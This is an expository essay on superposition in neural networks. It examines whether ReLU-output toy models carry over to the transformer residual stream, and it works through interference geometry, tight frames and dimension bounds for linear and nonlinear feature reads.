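# Interference in the residual stream and the limits of ReLU-output toy models of superposition

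## The toy model and the residual stream

A neural network turns its input into vectors of numbers called activations. Many researchers think that each property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French, has its own direction in the space of those vectors. These properties are called features, and each has a strength. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than this space has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so the features' directions would overlap, and any measurement of one feature would include a small contribution from the others, called interference.

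The standard account of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which studies very small networks trained on artificial data. The main network ends in a row of ReLUs, one for each feature. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, which removes much of the interference in this network. Language models are transformers, which carry information from layer to layer in a vector called the residual stream. This vector has no unit for each feature and no ReLU of its own. The toy model's predictions about how features are arranged and how much interference a network can tolerate may therefore fail for the residual stream.

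### Three features in a plane

In a small example, activations have two coordinates and there are three features: the text is in French, the text is about music, and the text is a contract. Each feature's direction is an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows are 120 degrees apart. If an input has the French feature with strength 1 and neither of the others, its activation vector equals the French arrow. The simplest way to measure a feature is a linear read, which is the dot product of the activation vector with a fixed read vector, here the feature's own arrow. The read gives 1 for French. It gives −½, the cosine of 120 degrees, for both music and contract, although neither is present.

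For a French text about music, the activation vector is the sum of the French and music arrows. The readings are 1 − ½ = ½ for French, ½ for music and −1 for contract. Applying a ReLU to each reading gives 1, 0 and 0 for the first text, which is correct, and ½, ½ and 0 for the second. The ReLU corrects the reading of the absent feature, but the readings of the two present features stay at half their true strength, and no ReLU can restore them.

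This is why sparsity matters. A feature is sparse if most inputs lack it. If n is the number of features and k is the number active at once, the example has n = 3 and d = 2, and the ReLU readings are perfect as long as k = 1. Overlaps can also be smaller in higher dimensions than in this two-dimensional example. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with d. In a space of thousands of dimensions, any one pair of features can interfere very little, and the trouble comes from many small interference terms adding up.

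### The ReLU-output model

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues used synthetic ones. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. The entry xᵢ is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so (1 − S)n features are active on average. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets the weight of its error in the loss. The list x represents the neurons of an imagined, much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

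The toy network compresses x to d numbers and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction along which feature i enters h, its write vector. Multiplication by the transpose Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of those same columns, so the write vector doubles as the read vector. (A transformer has separate matrices for writing and reading, and nothing forces the two to agree.) For a single feature the output is

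x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is the interference. The bias bᵢ is a learned constant with two uses. It lets the network output the average value of a feature that it does not store, and when it is negative it works as a threshold that discards small positive interference. The choice of data helps the ReLU as well. No feature ever has a strength below zero, so a negative reading is always an error, and cutting it off never costs anything.

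Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same model without the ReLU, x′ = Wᵀh + b. This linear model never uses superposition. With n = 20 and d = 5, it stores the five most important features at right angles and drops the other fifteen, regardless of sparsity. The ReLU model does the same when features are dense. As features become sparser, it stores more than five, at first by placing less important features in antipodal pairs, where two features point in exactly opposite directions.

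The sequence is clearest in an even smaller network, with five features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that on dense data it represented only the two most important features, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon, in which neighbours interfere positively. With 400 equally important features and d = 30, the network stayed near half a dimension per feature, the ratio for antipodal pairs, over a wide range of sparsities. Elsewhere features formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms, and the loss function explains why these arrangements are favoured.

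Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated parts of the work, so the findings are solid as facts about this network. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood added in a comment published with the paper that the diagrams of when superposition sets in looked quite different with other activation functions. This was an early sign that the outcome depends on the choice of nonlinearity as well as on sparsity.

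The ReLU also loosens the condition for storing features without interference. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* calls the toy model's features "ReLU-linear" to distinguish them from linear features. Linear features avoid interference only if their directions are all perpendicular, while ReLU-linear features only need dot products of zero or less with each other. This means d dimensions can hold 2d ReLU-linear features, two pointing in opposite directions along each of d perpendicular axes. In two dimensions, that makes four features, compared with two for a linear readout. The count assumes that opposite features are never active together, since they would cancel.

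### What reads the residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of d numbers at each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as a communication channel. It starts as the token's embedding, every layer adds its output to it, and it does no processing itself. The paper also gives a reason to expect superposition in the stream. An MLP layer, the part of a transformer that contains neurons, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have therefore already written to the stream, and another 100 have yet to read from it.

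In the common pre-normalization design, one block does the following to the stream vector hₜ at position t:

uₜ = hₜ + Σ_heads W_O Σₛ Aₜₛ W_V N(hₛ)

new hₜ = uₜ + W_out σ(W_in N(uₜ))

N is normalization, which rescales the whole vector to a fixed size. The first line is attention. Each of several heads takes the vectors at the current and earlier positions s, multiplies them by a value map W_V, mixes them with weights Aₜₛ, and adds the mixture to the stream through W_O. To compute the weights, each head takes the dot product of a query, W_Q N(hₜ), with a key for each position, W_K N(hₛ). These dot products are the attention scores, and a softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The second line is the MLP, whose activation function σ is a ReLU or a smoother variant. After the last block, the output layer W_U computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax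 turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

| Reader of the stream | Result of the linear step | First nonlinearity after it | What that nonlinearity acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key maps (W_Q, W_K) | Queries and keys, whose dot products are the scores | Softmax | Attention scores, one per head for each pair of positions |
| Value map (W_V) | A vector, which the head mixes and writes back | None before the result is in the stream again | Nothing at this stage |
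| MLP input weights (W_in) | One number per neuron | σ | Neurons |
| Output layer (W_U) | One score per vocabulary token | Softmax | Token scores, which it turns into probabilities |

In the three-arrow example, a value map that reads music gets −½ from the French text without music. The head scales that −½ by its attention weight and copies it into the stream at another position, and no function on the way sets it to zero. A neuron is closer to the toy model's output unit, because its input weights can match the read vector of one feature, in which case its ReLU filters that feature as the toy ReLU does. But a neuron can also combine features. If its input weights equal twice the French arrow plus the music arrow, the same text produces 2 − ½ = 1½. This total is positive, so the ReLU passes it on with the interference included. Only experiments can settle how often trained MLPs filter single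 features.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that starting with a matrix multiplication does not make a function any more linear. An MLP as a whole can approximate complicated functions of its input, and normalization is itself nonlinear. The objection is correct for the sublayer as a whole, and it means that a transformer might undo some interference by a less direct route than a ReLU for each feature. But W_in still adds the features together into neurons before the first activation function, σ, acts. At the output layer, the linear description holds nearly to the end. The same note acknowledges that the predictions are log-linear in the last layer, meaning that the log-probabilities are a linear function of the normalized stream, up to a constant that all tokens share.

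### Why there is no filter inside the stream

A residual stream without nonlinearities is unusual. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that ResNets, the closest widely used architecture, have activation functions on the residual stream or wherever a layer accesses it. A symmetry of the transformer architecture rules out such activation functions.

A basis is privileged if something in the architecture makes the individual coordinates special, as σ does for the neurons of an MLP. The residual stream has no privileged basis. If we apply any rotation R to the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, and undo it in every matrix that reads from the stream, the network computes the same function as before. The toy model's h can also be rotated without changing the output, since (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW. If a ReLU acted on each coordinate of the stream, the rotation would generally change the function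 the network computes, because the ReLU's effect depends on the choice of axes. For example, the ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) carried out the rotation on a trained model. They first replaced LayerNorm, which depends slightly on the coordinates, with a form of RMSNorm that divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies it by a single learned scale. The altered model performed as well as the original. When they rotated all its weights at random, the loss changed only slightly from its baseline of about 3.02 nats, by much less than it varies between random seeds.

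In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream nevertheless behave differently from randomly chosen axes. In a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values at some point. Random axes would not produce such values. They suspected the Adam optimizer, because it scales the training step separately for each coordinate. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* examines this explanation with a thought experiment in which the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward. Plain stochastic gradient descent would produce the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam would produce a different one. On this account, the extreme values are a by-product of training. They also seem unnecessary, since models that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained with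 a rotated stream did not show the pattern in the stream and performed essentially as well.

A filter on the residual stream's coordinates would have only d units, whereas the toy model has n ReLUs, one per feature, because they act after Wᵀ has expanded h into n numbers. To remove interference from a transformer's stream, a layer has to read the stream, compute a correction and add it back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons and attention heads that appear to read information and write back its negative, though they could not tell whether the deletion was general or conditional on the input.

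### The reason for the output ReLU

Elhage and colleagues argue that it is principled to end the toy model with a ReLU, because an activation function will be present when a real network uses features to compute something. On this view, h stores the features and the output represents their use. The argument is persuasive for the step from the stream into an MLP, but it assumes that the activation function is applied to each feature separately, which that step does not guarantee.

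Elhage and colleagues offered h only as a possible analogue of word embeddings and the residual stream. They said that they perhaps cared more about layers with neurons, for which they built other toy models with a ReLU in the hidden layer. Their evidence that the toy models are realistic also comes from neurons rather than from measurements of the residual stream. Many real neurons respond to several unrelated things, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to only one. Such neurons become more common in the later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, and there are many in the first MLP layer of transformers. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They consider superposition itself likely to carry over and the geometry much less certain, and they list the realism of the toy models among their open questions. *Superposition is not “just”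 neuron polysemanticity* raises the more specific doubt that the toy network incurs a penalty for any positive interference, while real networks presumably learn to ignore interference that is small enough.

h closely resembles the residual stream. Both are sums of write vectors in a space without a privileged basis, and both probably have to hold more features than they have dimensions. The toy model then computes Wᵢ · h separately for each feature, adds bᵢ, and sets any negative result to zero before anything else can depend on it. What in a transformer corresponds to that ReLU?

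## How a ReLU output changes the best arrangement of features

The output ReLU changes which overlaps between write vectors count as errors. In a linear model, readings of −½ and +½ for an absent feature cause the same squared error. In the ReLU model, only the positive reading adds to the loss, because the ReLU sets the negative one to zero. This asymmetry accounts for many of the shapes in the toy model, especially antipodal pairs.

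### The loss, term by term

Suppose that all features are equally important, uncorrelated and have the same variance v. In the linear model x′ = WᵀWx + b, the best bias cancels the average error, and the expected loss is

L = v [Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²]

Elhage and colleagues call the first sum the feature benefit, because it shrinks as more features reach full length, and the second sum the interference. Each pair of features contributes the square of its overlap to the interference, so the sign of the overlap has no effect. Sparsity affects the loss only through v, which multiplies both sums, so it doesn't change which W is best.

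The ReLU model has no formula this simple, because its error depends on which features are active together. Elhage and colleagues sort the inputs by the number k of active features:

L = Σₖ (1 − S)ᵏ Sⁿ⁻ᵏ Lₖ

Here Lₖ adds up the loss over every choice of k active features. L₀ is Σᵢ ReLU(bᵢ)², a penalty on positive biases. For one active feature at full strength, again with equal importances,

L₁ = Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

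With a bias of zero, an overlap of −0.8 adds no squared error in the ReLU model, but it adds 0.64 in the linear model. An overlap of +0.3 adds 0.09 in both. A bias of −0.3 removes the error from the positive overlap as well, but it also lowers the feature's own reading by 0.3, so the write vector has to be longer to compensate.

If every write vector has length 1 and every bias is zero, the first sum is zero and the loss depends only on the vectors' directions. Elhage and colleagues compare this case to the Thomson problem, in which charges on a sphere repel one another and spread out. For two vectors at an angle θ, the linear penalty is cos²θ. It is zero at 90 degrees and equally high for identical and opposite vectors, because reversing a vector doesn't change it. The ReLU penalty is the same up to 90 degrees and zero from there to 180, so the ReLU loss pushes two vectors apart only if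 the angle between them is less than 90 degrees.

### Two active features

Negative overlap is no longer harmless when both features are active. If both are at full strength, the reading of feature i is ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bᵢ), and a negative overlap lowers it. When a feature is absent, two small positive overlaps can together exceed the threshold even if neither would alone.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, turn this into an exact condition. They let each feature be either on or off, and ask when some bias makes the ReLU output positive for exactly the features that are on. This works for every input with at most k active features if and only if, for each feature i,

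(sum of the k largest positive overlaps with i) + (sum of the sizes of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps with i) < ‖Wᵢ‖²

The two sums differ in length because the number of other features that can be active depends on whether feature i is on. When feature i is off, up to k others can raise its reading, and the threshold must be at least that high. When feature i is on, at most k − 1 others can be active, and its reading must exceed the threshold even if all of them lower it. At k = 1 the second sum is empty, so negative overlap does no harm, but from k = 2 onward it counts in full.

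Three arrows 120 degrees apart meet the condition for k = 2, since their overlaps have size ½, which is less than 1. This fits the example of the French text about music, where the ReLU readings were half strength for the two correct features and zero for the third. An antipodal pair fails at k = 2 because its overlap of −1 has size 1.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare their condition with a cruder one that ignores the signs of the overlaps and requires only that the k − 1 largest in absolute value add up to less than ‖Wᵢ‖². The number of active features that a network can tolerate is at most the number this cruder condition allows and at least half that number, rounded down. The two numbers are equal if no overlap is positive. By this worst-case measure, having only negative overlaps therefore increases the number of tolerable active features by at most a factor of about two.

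Elhage and colleagues base most of their explanation on L₁, because L₀ and L₁ dominate as S approaches 1. This requires the average number of active features, (1 − S)n, to be well below 1. With 400 features at 99% sparsity, four are active on average, and about 91% of inputs have two or more. Elhage and colleagues partly answer this problem by noting that features often interfere with only a few others. A feature in an antipodal pair is affected only by its partner, which is active 1% of the time at 99% sparsity. Analyzing one active feature at a time is therefore reasonable for pairs and triangles, but much less reasonable when each feature overlaps with hundreds of others.

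### Two features in one dimension

The next three examples apply these formulas directly and are not published results. The smallest has two features and one dimension, with write vectors +1 and −1 and no bias. If only the first feature is active, with strength x, then h = x and the two readings are x and −x. The ReLU turns them into x and 0, which is correct at every strength. A linear read gives −x for the absent feature, which at full strength is −1, as large in magnitude as the true reading.

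If both features are active, the ReLU output for the stronger feature is the difference between their strengths, and the output for the weaker feature is zero. If they are equally strong, both outputs are zero.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, calculate when this trade reduces total error. They start from a network that stores d features at right angles and add one more, opposite to an existing one. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let strengths be uniform between 0 and 1, as in the original toy model. By their formula, storing the extra feature then removes an error of p/3 − p²/4, which the network would otherwise make by outputting the feature's average. It adds an error of p²/3, which arises only when both features in the opposite pair are active. Total error therefore falls whenever p is below 4/7, or sparsity is above about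 43%. For very sparse, independent features, the error removed is proportional to p and the error added to p², so Guo and colleagues conclude that storing only d features at right angles is never optimal in the ReLU model.

In the linear model, adding the opposite feature at full length doubles the loss from v to 2v, however sparse the features are.

### Five features in a plane

Adding a fifth feature to a plane forces some positive overlap. In a regular pentagon, each vector has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with overlap 0.31, and two farther vectors at 144 degrees, with overlap −0.81. Under a linear read, one feature at full strength causes a total squared interference of 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 1.5, which is worse than the error of 1 from outputting zero for all five features. A ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero, so only the neighbours contribute and the total falls to 0.19.

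A negative bias can remove the rest. Full-strength readings are exact if the present feature reads 1 and its neighbours read 0:

‖W‖² + b = 1

0.309 ‖W‖² + b = 0

The solution is a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447. With these values, the model underestimates weak features. It outputs only 0.28 for a feature with strength ½, and zero for one with strength below 0.31.

The best compromise depends on how feature strengths vary. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived the exact loss for inputs with one active feature whose strength is uniform between 0 and 1, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. For networks with d = 2, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. Their pentagon has a weaker bias than the one that reproduces full-strength features exactly, so it lets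 some interference through.

| Pentagon | Squared length | Bias | Present feature at full strength | Each neighbour | Weakest strength that registers | Squared error, averaged over strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | any | 0.50 |
| ReLU without bias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | any | 0.064 |
| ReLU, exact at full strength | 1.447 | −0.447 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.032 |
| ReLU, values of Chen and colleagues | 1.370 | −0.282 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.016 |

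The gain from 0.50 to 0.016 holds when only one feature is active. If two features that are not neighbours are active in the pentagon that is exact at full strength, each pushes the other below the threshold, so both outputs are zero. The absent feature between them receives positive interference from both, so its output is 0.45. Half of the ten possible pairs fail this way.

Chen and colleagues also studied six features in a plane. A hexagon has an expected error of 0.048 per feature, against 0.069 for a pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature. Adding the sixth feature triples the error on each of the other five, from 0.016 to 0.048, but lowers the total. Training does not always reach the best shape. Chen and colleagues did not see gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though their theory and their sampling of possible networks both favoured the hexagon once there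 was enough data.

### Four features in a plane

With four features, the two kinds of reader lead to different choices of arrangement. One option is a square, with vectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where each vector has one overlap of −1 and two of 0. Another uses four lines 45 degrees apart, with vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, where each vector has two overlaps of size 0.71 and one of 0. The squared overlaps add up to 1 per feature in both arrangements, so the linear loss is the same.

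The square has a lower ReLU loss than the four lines because its vectors have no positive overlap, so it needs no bias. When only one feature is active, the square's readings are exact at every strength. On the four lines, each vector can point either way along its line, but every choice of directions leaves at least one pair with an overlap of +0.71. A bias strong enough to remove the resulting interference would also hide most weak activations of those two features.

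For a reader that has no ReLU and must avoid large false readings, the lines are better than the square. The largest absolute overlap between any two unit write vectors, called the coherence, is 0.71 for the lines and 1 for the square. In the square, a single active feature always makes an absent one look equally strong with the sign reversed, which never happens on the lines.

With linear reads, the two arrangements tie in squared error on every input, not only on average. In both, the total squared error equals the sum of the squared strengths, so any two features at full strength give an error of 2. The arrangements differ only in how that error is distributed among the features. In the square, two opposite features at full strength cancel, so both read 0. On the lines, two features at right angles are read correctly, but an absent feature halfway between them reads 1.41 (or −1.41, for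 some other choices of direction). Low coherence therefore limits a linear reader's false readings when one feature is active, but not necessarily when two are.

### Tight frames, and a tie in the linear model

The square and the four lines tie because both are tight frames. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues define it, the columns of W form a tight frame if

WWᵀ = A·I

for some positive number A, where I is the identity matrix in d dimensions. This means that the write vectors cover all directions evenly. For any unit vector u, the squares of its dot products with all the write vectors add up to A. If the n write vectors have length 1, then A = n/d.

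For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the sum of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² over all i and j, including i = j, is at least n²/d, and only tight frames reach this minimum. The triangle, the square, the four lines and the pentagon are all tight frames. For the pentagon, the minimum is 12.5. The i = j terms contribute 5, which leaves 7.5 for interference, or 1.5 per feature. A tight frame is called equiangular if all overlaps between different vectors have the same size, as in the triangle. Equiangular tight frames also have the lowest coherence that n and d allow.

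When features are equally important and uncorrelated, a linear model has many best solutions, which are tight frames. Storing d features and dropping the rest is only one kind, though linear models are often described as always doing this. The linear model did keep only the top five features in the experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, but Elhage and colleagues had given feature i an importance of 0.7ⁱ, and unequal importances make that the only best solution.

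The linear loss is v times the sum of the squared entries of I − WᵀW, where I is now the identity matrix for n features. WᵀW has at most d eigenvalues that are not zero. If these are λ₁ to λ_d, the loss becomes

L = v [(n − d) + Σₑ (1 − λₑ)²]

with the sum running over e from 1 to d. The lowest possible value is v(n − d), which the model reaches whenever every λₑ equals 1. That is the same as saying that W is a tight frame with A = 1. Keeping d features at right angles and dropping the other n − d meets this condition. So does spreading all n features evenly over the d dimensions, if each write vector has a squared length of d/n.

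For five features in a plane, dropping three gives a loss of 3v. Keeping all five in a pentagon, with a squared length of 0.4 for each vector, gives the same loss. Each feature's own reading falls short by 0.6, which contributes 0.36v, and its interference contributes another 0.24v, so the total over five features is 3v. In the smallest case, an antipodal pair with squared lengths of ½ has a loss of v, the same as dropping one of the two features.

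Without the ReLU, the model is linear, and Elhage and colleagues are right that a linear model never achieves a lower loss by representing more features than it has dimensions. For equal, uncorrelated features, though, superposition doesn't raise the loss either, so it can still occur. Minimizing the loss amounts to finding the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and when all features vary equally, no direction is better than another. Differences in importance, correlations between features or a different loss can make superposition either better or worse than the alternative.

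The tie depends on the shorter write vectors. A later layer could multiply the pentagon's readings by 2.5 to restore a present feature's reading from 0.4 to 1, but this would also multiply the interference by 2.5. The readings would then match those of the unit pentagon, which has a squared interference of 1.5.

### Do the newer theories need the ReLU?

Two theories from 2026 describe the ReLU model at much larger sizes, and they depend on the ReLU to very different degrees. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, start from a measure by Elhage and colleagues of how much of a dimension each feature occupies:

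Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum includes j = i. A feature at right angles to all others has Dᵢ = 1, and a feature in an antipodal pair has Dᵢ = ½. The total over all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions that W uses. When it reaches that number, capacity is saturated.

The main theorem of Ivanov and colleagues is that saturation forces spectral localization. Every write vector must then be an eigenvector of WWᵀ, so the matrix can change its length but not its direction. The features divide into groups that occupy orthogonal subspaces, so features in different groups never interfere. Each group forms a tight frame within its subspace. In the paper's example, five features share three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an antipodal pair along the remaining axis. Dᵢ is ⅔ for each feature in the triangle and ½ for each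 in the pair, so the five values sum to 3, the number of dimensions.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to set an upper limit for each Dᵢ, and the fact that these limits add up to the number of dimensions. It does not use the ReLU. The theorem assumes saturation, which Ivanov and colleagues support with 3,200 training runs of the ReLU model, with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 99%. The sum of the Dᵢ was close to the number of dimensions throughout, with small departures at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several eigenspaces.

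Since the theorem concerns only W, it covers the linear model too. Every best linear solution for equal, uncorrelated features has WWᵀ = I, so it saturates capacity and every write vector is an eigenvector. The theorem cannot distinguish the square from the four lines, because both have WWᵀ = 2I and Dᵢ = ½ for every feature. To tell such shapes apart, Ivanov and colleagues look at the full table of overlaps within a group, and they acknowledge that being a tight frame determines the shape only for a simplex, such as the triangle. Spectral localization explains why features form separate groups once capacity is full, but not why training the ReLU model so often produces groups with negative overlaps.

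Applying this theorem to a transformer would require new evidence. Ivanov and colleagues have checked saturation only in toy models, and they attribute the clean results there mainly to the autoencoder design, in which the training signal depends on W only through the overlaps WᵀW. The signal no longer depends only on these overlaps when the read and write vectors are separate.

The theory of Guo and colleagues depends on the ReLU. They trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features and varied the number of dimensions, d. In one series, 50 features were active on average. At small d, features with identical statistics split into two groups, one with write vectors of substantial length and one with write vectors near zero. As d grew, the network represented more features, until at a critical value of d it represented all 10,000. They call this a transition from partial to full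 representation. Even before the transition, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

The explanation compares the loss from dropping a feature, which does not depend on the width d, with the interference from storing it, which falls as d grows. Interference also rises with the number of active features, k, so the critical width rises nearly in proportion to k. The loss calculation treats the interference on each feature as Gaussian noise with the variance that a tight frame would give. This is an approximation, not a proof, but its predictions matched the trained networks well.

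This calculation depends on the ReLU and its bias. Nearly all of the 10,000 features are absent from any given input, and a threshold of a few standard deviations removes most of the noise on their readings. The threshold also adds error to the readings of present features, as in the pentagon. In the limit of many features, the remaining loss is proportional to the variance of feature strengths, because one fixed length and one fixed bias cannot suit both weak and strong features. The linear model with equal, uncorrelated features has no such transition. Its loss falls linearly as d grows, and full and partial representation give the same loss at every width.

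The one-sided discount for negative overlap, by contrast, has almost no role in this theory. It treats interference as Gaussian noise centred on zero, which is as likely to be positive as negative, so the signs of individual overlaps don't matter. This is reasonable because the sum of n unit vectors cannot have a negative squared length, so the average overlap between them cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1). With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that limit is −0.0001, while a typical overlap in a tight frame is about 0.03 in size, so positive and negative overlaps have to balance almost exactly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a related result for equiangular tight frames with more than d + 1 vectors, in which at most one vector can have overlaps that are mostly of one sign.

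In small networks, the ReLU affects the best arrangement of features by removing the error from negative overlap, while in large, crowded networks it mainly acts as a threshold. A linear read does neither. With n = 10,000 unit write vectors in d = 1,000 dimensions, each feature active at full strength adds an average squared error of at least n/d − 1 = 9, summed over all the readings. Reporting zero everywhere would give an error of 1 per active feature.

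## Mathematical limits on linear reads

A linear readout of a crowded space has a higher total squared error over all n readings than a readout that always reports zero. But a transformer layer does not take all n readings, and any single one may still be accurate enough to use. The number of dimensions needed for accurate reading depends on whether the readout can be nonlinear, and on whether it must work on every possible input or only on almost all of them.

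### Representation and accessibility

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector h is a sum of write vectors weighted by feature strengths, as in the toy model. Linear accessibility means that each feature i also has a read vector Rᵢ whose dot product with h is within some tolerance ε of the true strength xᵢ. Linear representation does not imply linear accessibility when there are more features than dimensions, although Elhage and colleagues wrote that it makes features linearly accessible to the next layer.

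An antipodal pair is a simple counterexample. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) take two independent features, each on with probability p and otherwise off, and store them in one dimension. ReLU readings explain a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as the features become sparser. The best linear reading explains exactly half, however sparse the features are. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) says a feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it to a chosen accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can. Much of the superposition that the ReLU toy model learns is non-linear.

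### How the number of dimensions grows

Call an input k-sparse if at most k features are active in it, with strengths between −1 and 1. If any method of decoding is allowable, a classical result from the field of compressed sensing applies. The number of dimensions needed is of the order of

k log(n/k)

One method that achieves this is basis pursuit. Among all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed vector, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. The write vectors must satisfy restricted isometry, meaning that they roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse list of strengths. Two different sparse lists then never produce the same vector. Random directions meet this condition with high probability. The three arrows for French, music and contract fail it if all three features can be active together, because the arrows add up to zero. As Shi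 and colleagues point out, no decoder of any kind can then distinguish an input with every feature from an input with none.

For linear reads that must work on every k-sparse input, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions of the order of k² log n is enough, and that at least a constant times

(k²/log k) log(n/k)

is necessary. Up to logarithms, then, the requirement grows with the square of the number of active features, where compressed sensing needs growth only in proportion to it. The total number of features matters much less. With k fixed, n can grow exponentially with d even under linear reading, which supports the basic claim of superposition.

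Garg and colleagues show that k² log n dimensions are enough by choosing random write vectors and using them as read vectors too. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k active features shift a reading by less than ε in total. Random unit vectors typically overlap by about 1/√d, so overlaps this small require d on the order of (k/ε)², and the extra factor of log n ensures that the bound holds for all pairs at once.

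The proof that no linear method can do much better starts from an n-by-n table with Rᵢ · Wⱼ in row i and column j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 so that each feature is read correctly when it is active alone. The off-diagonal entries are interference. Since each entry is a dot product of two vectors in d dimensions, the table's rank (its number of linearly independent rows) cannot exceed d. A theorem by Alon sets a minimum rank for any such table whose off-diagonal entries are all small. If d is below that minimum, at least one off-diagonal entry must be larger than ε/k.

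A single entry of that size can be within tolerance, because the tolerance applies to the sum of k entries. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's theorem to every group of n/(4k + 1) features and find that each group contains a pair with interference above ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then gives a lower bound on the total number of such pairs. This bound is high enough that some read vector must receive interference above ε/k from 2k features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly k of the features with that sign pushes the reading beyond ε.

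The quadratic growth comes from inputs in which all the interference on one feature has the same sign. The k overlaps of about 1/√d then add up to k/√d, so d has to grow in proportion to k² to keep the sum below a fixed tolerance. On an ordinary input the signs are mixed and the overlaps largely cancel. Their sum is about √(k/d), so d only has to grow in proportion to k.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, makes this argument exact. Vompa fixes a set of k active features, draws all n write vectors at random from the unit sphere, and uses each one as its own read vector. If the activation vector contains no other noise, the probability that any of the n readings is off by ε or more is at most δ as long as

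d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

This growth is on the order of k log n, close to the compressed-sensing rate, and reading each feature takes only a dot product.

### A million features, twenty active

Let n = 1,000,000 and k = 20, with a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01. If features are either on or off, a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 classifies them all correctly at this tolerance. The formula gives (2 × 20/0.25) × ln(200,000,000) ≈ 160 × 19.1, or about 3,060 dimensions. Many language models have a wider residual stream than that.

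At this width, interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d), or 0.08, so an error of 0.5 is more than six standard deviations. The formula limits the chance of such an error to about one in 100 million for a single reading, and the chance of at least one in a million readings to about 1%. Reading only one of the features with the same 1% chance of failure takes 850 dimensions.

The same 3,060 dimensions are far too few for the worst case. A typical absent feature has some overlap with each of the other 999,999 features. If the 20 with the largest positive overlaps are active, the false reading is about 1.6 by a Gaussian estimate, well above the reading of 1 that a present feature gives by itself. By the same estimate, keeping the false reading within the tolerance takes about 30,000 dimensions. With its explicit constants, the proof by Garg and colleagues proves that 88,000 dimensions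 are enough. Their lower bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a number to compare.

| Reader | Has to succeed on | Order of growth | For n = 1,000,000, k = 20, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoder | Every k-sparse input | k log(n/k) | 220, times an unspecified constant |
| Linear read | Every k-sparse input | Nearly k² log n | 88,000 are enough |
| Linear read | A given input, with 99% probability | k log n | 3,060 are enough |

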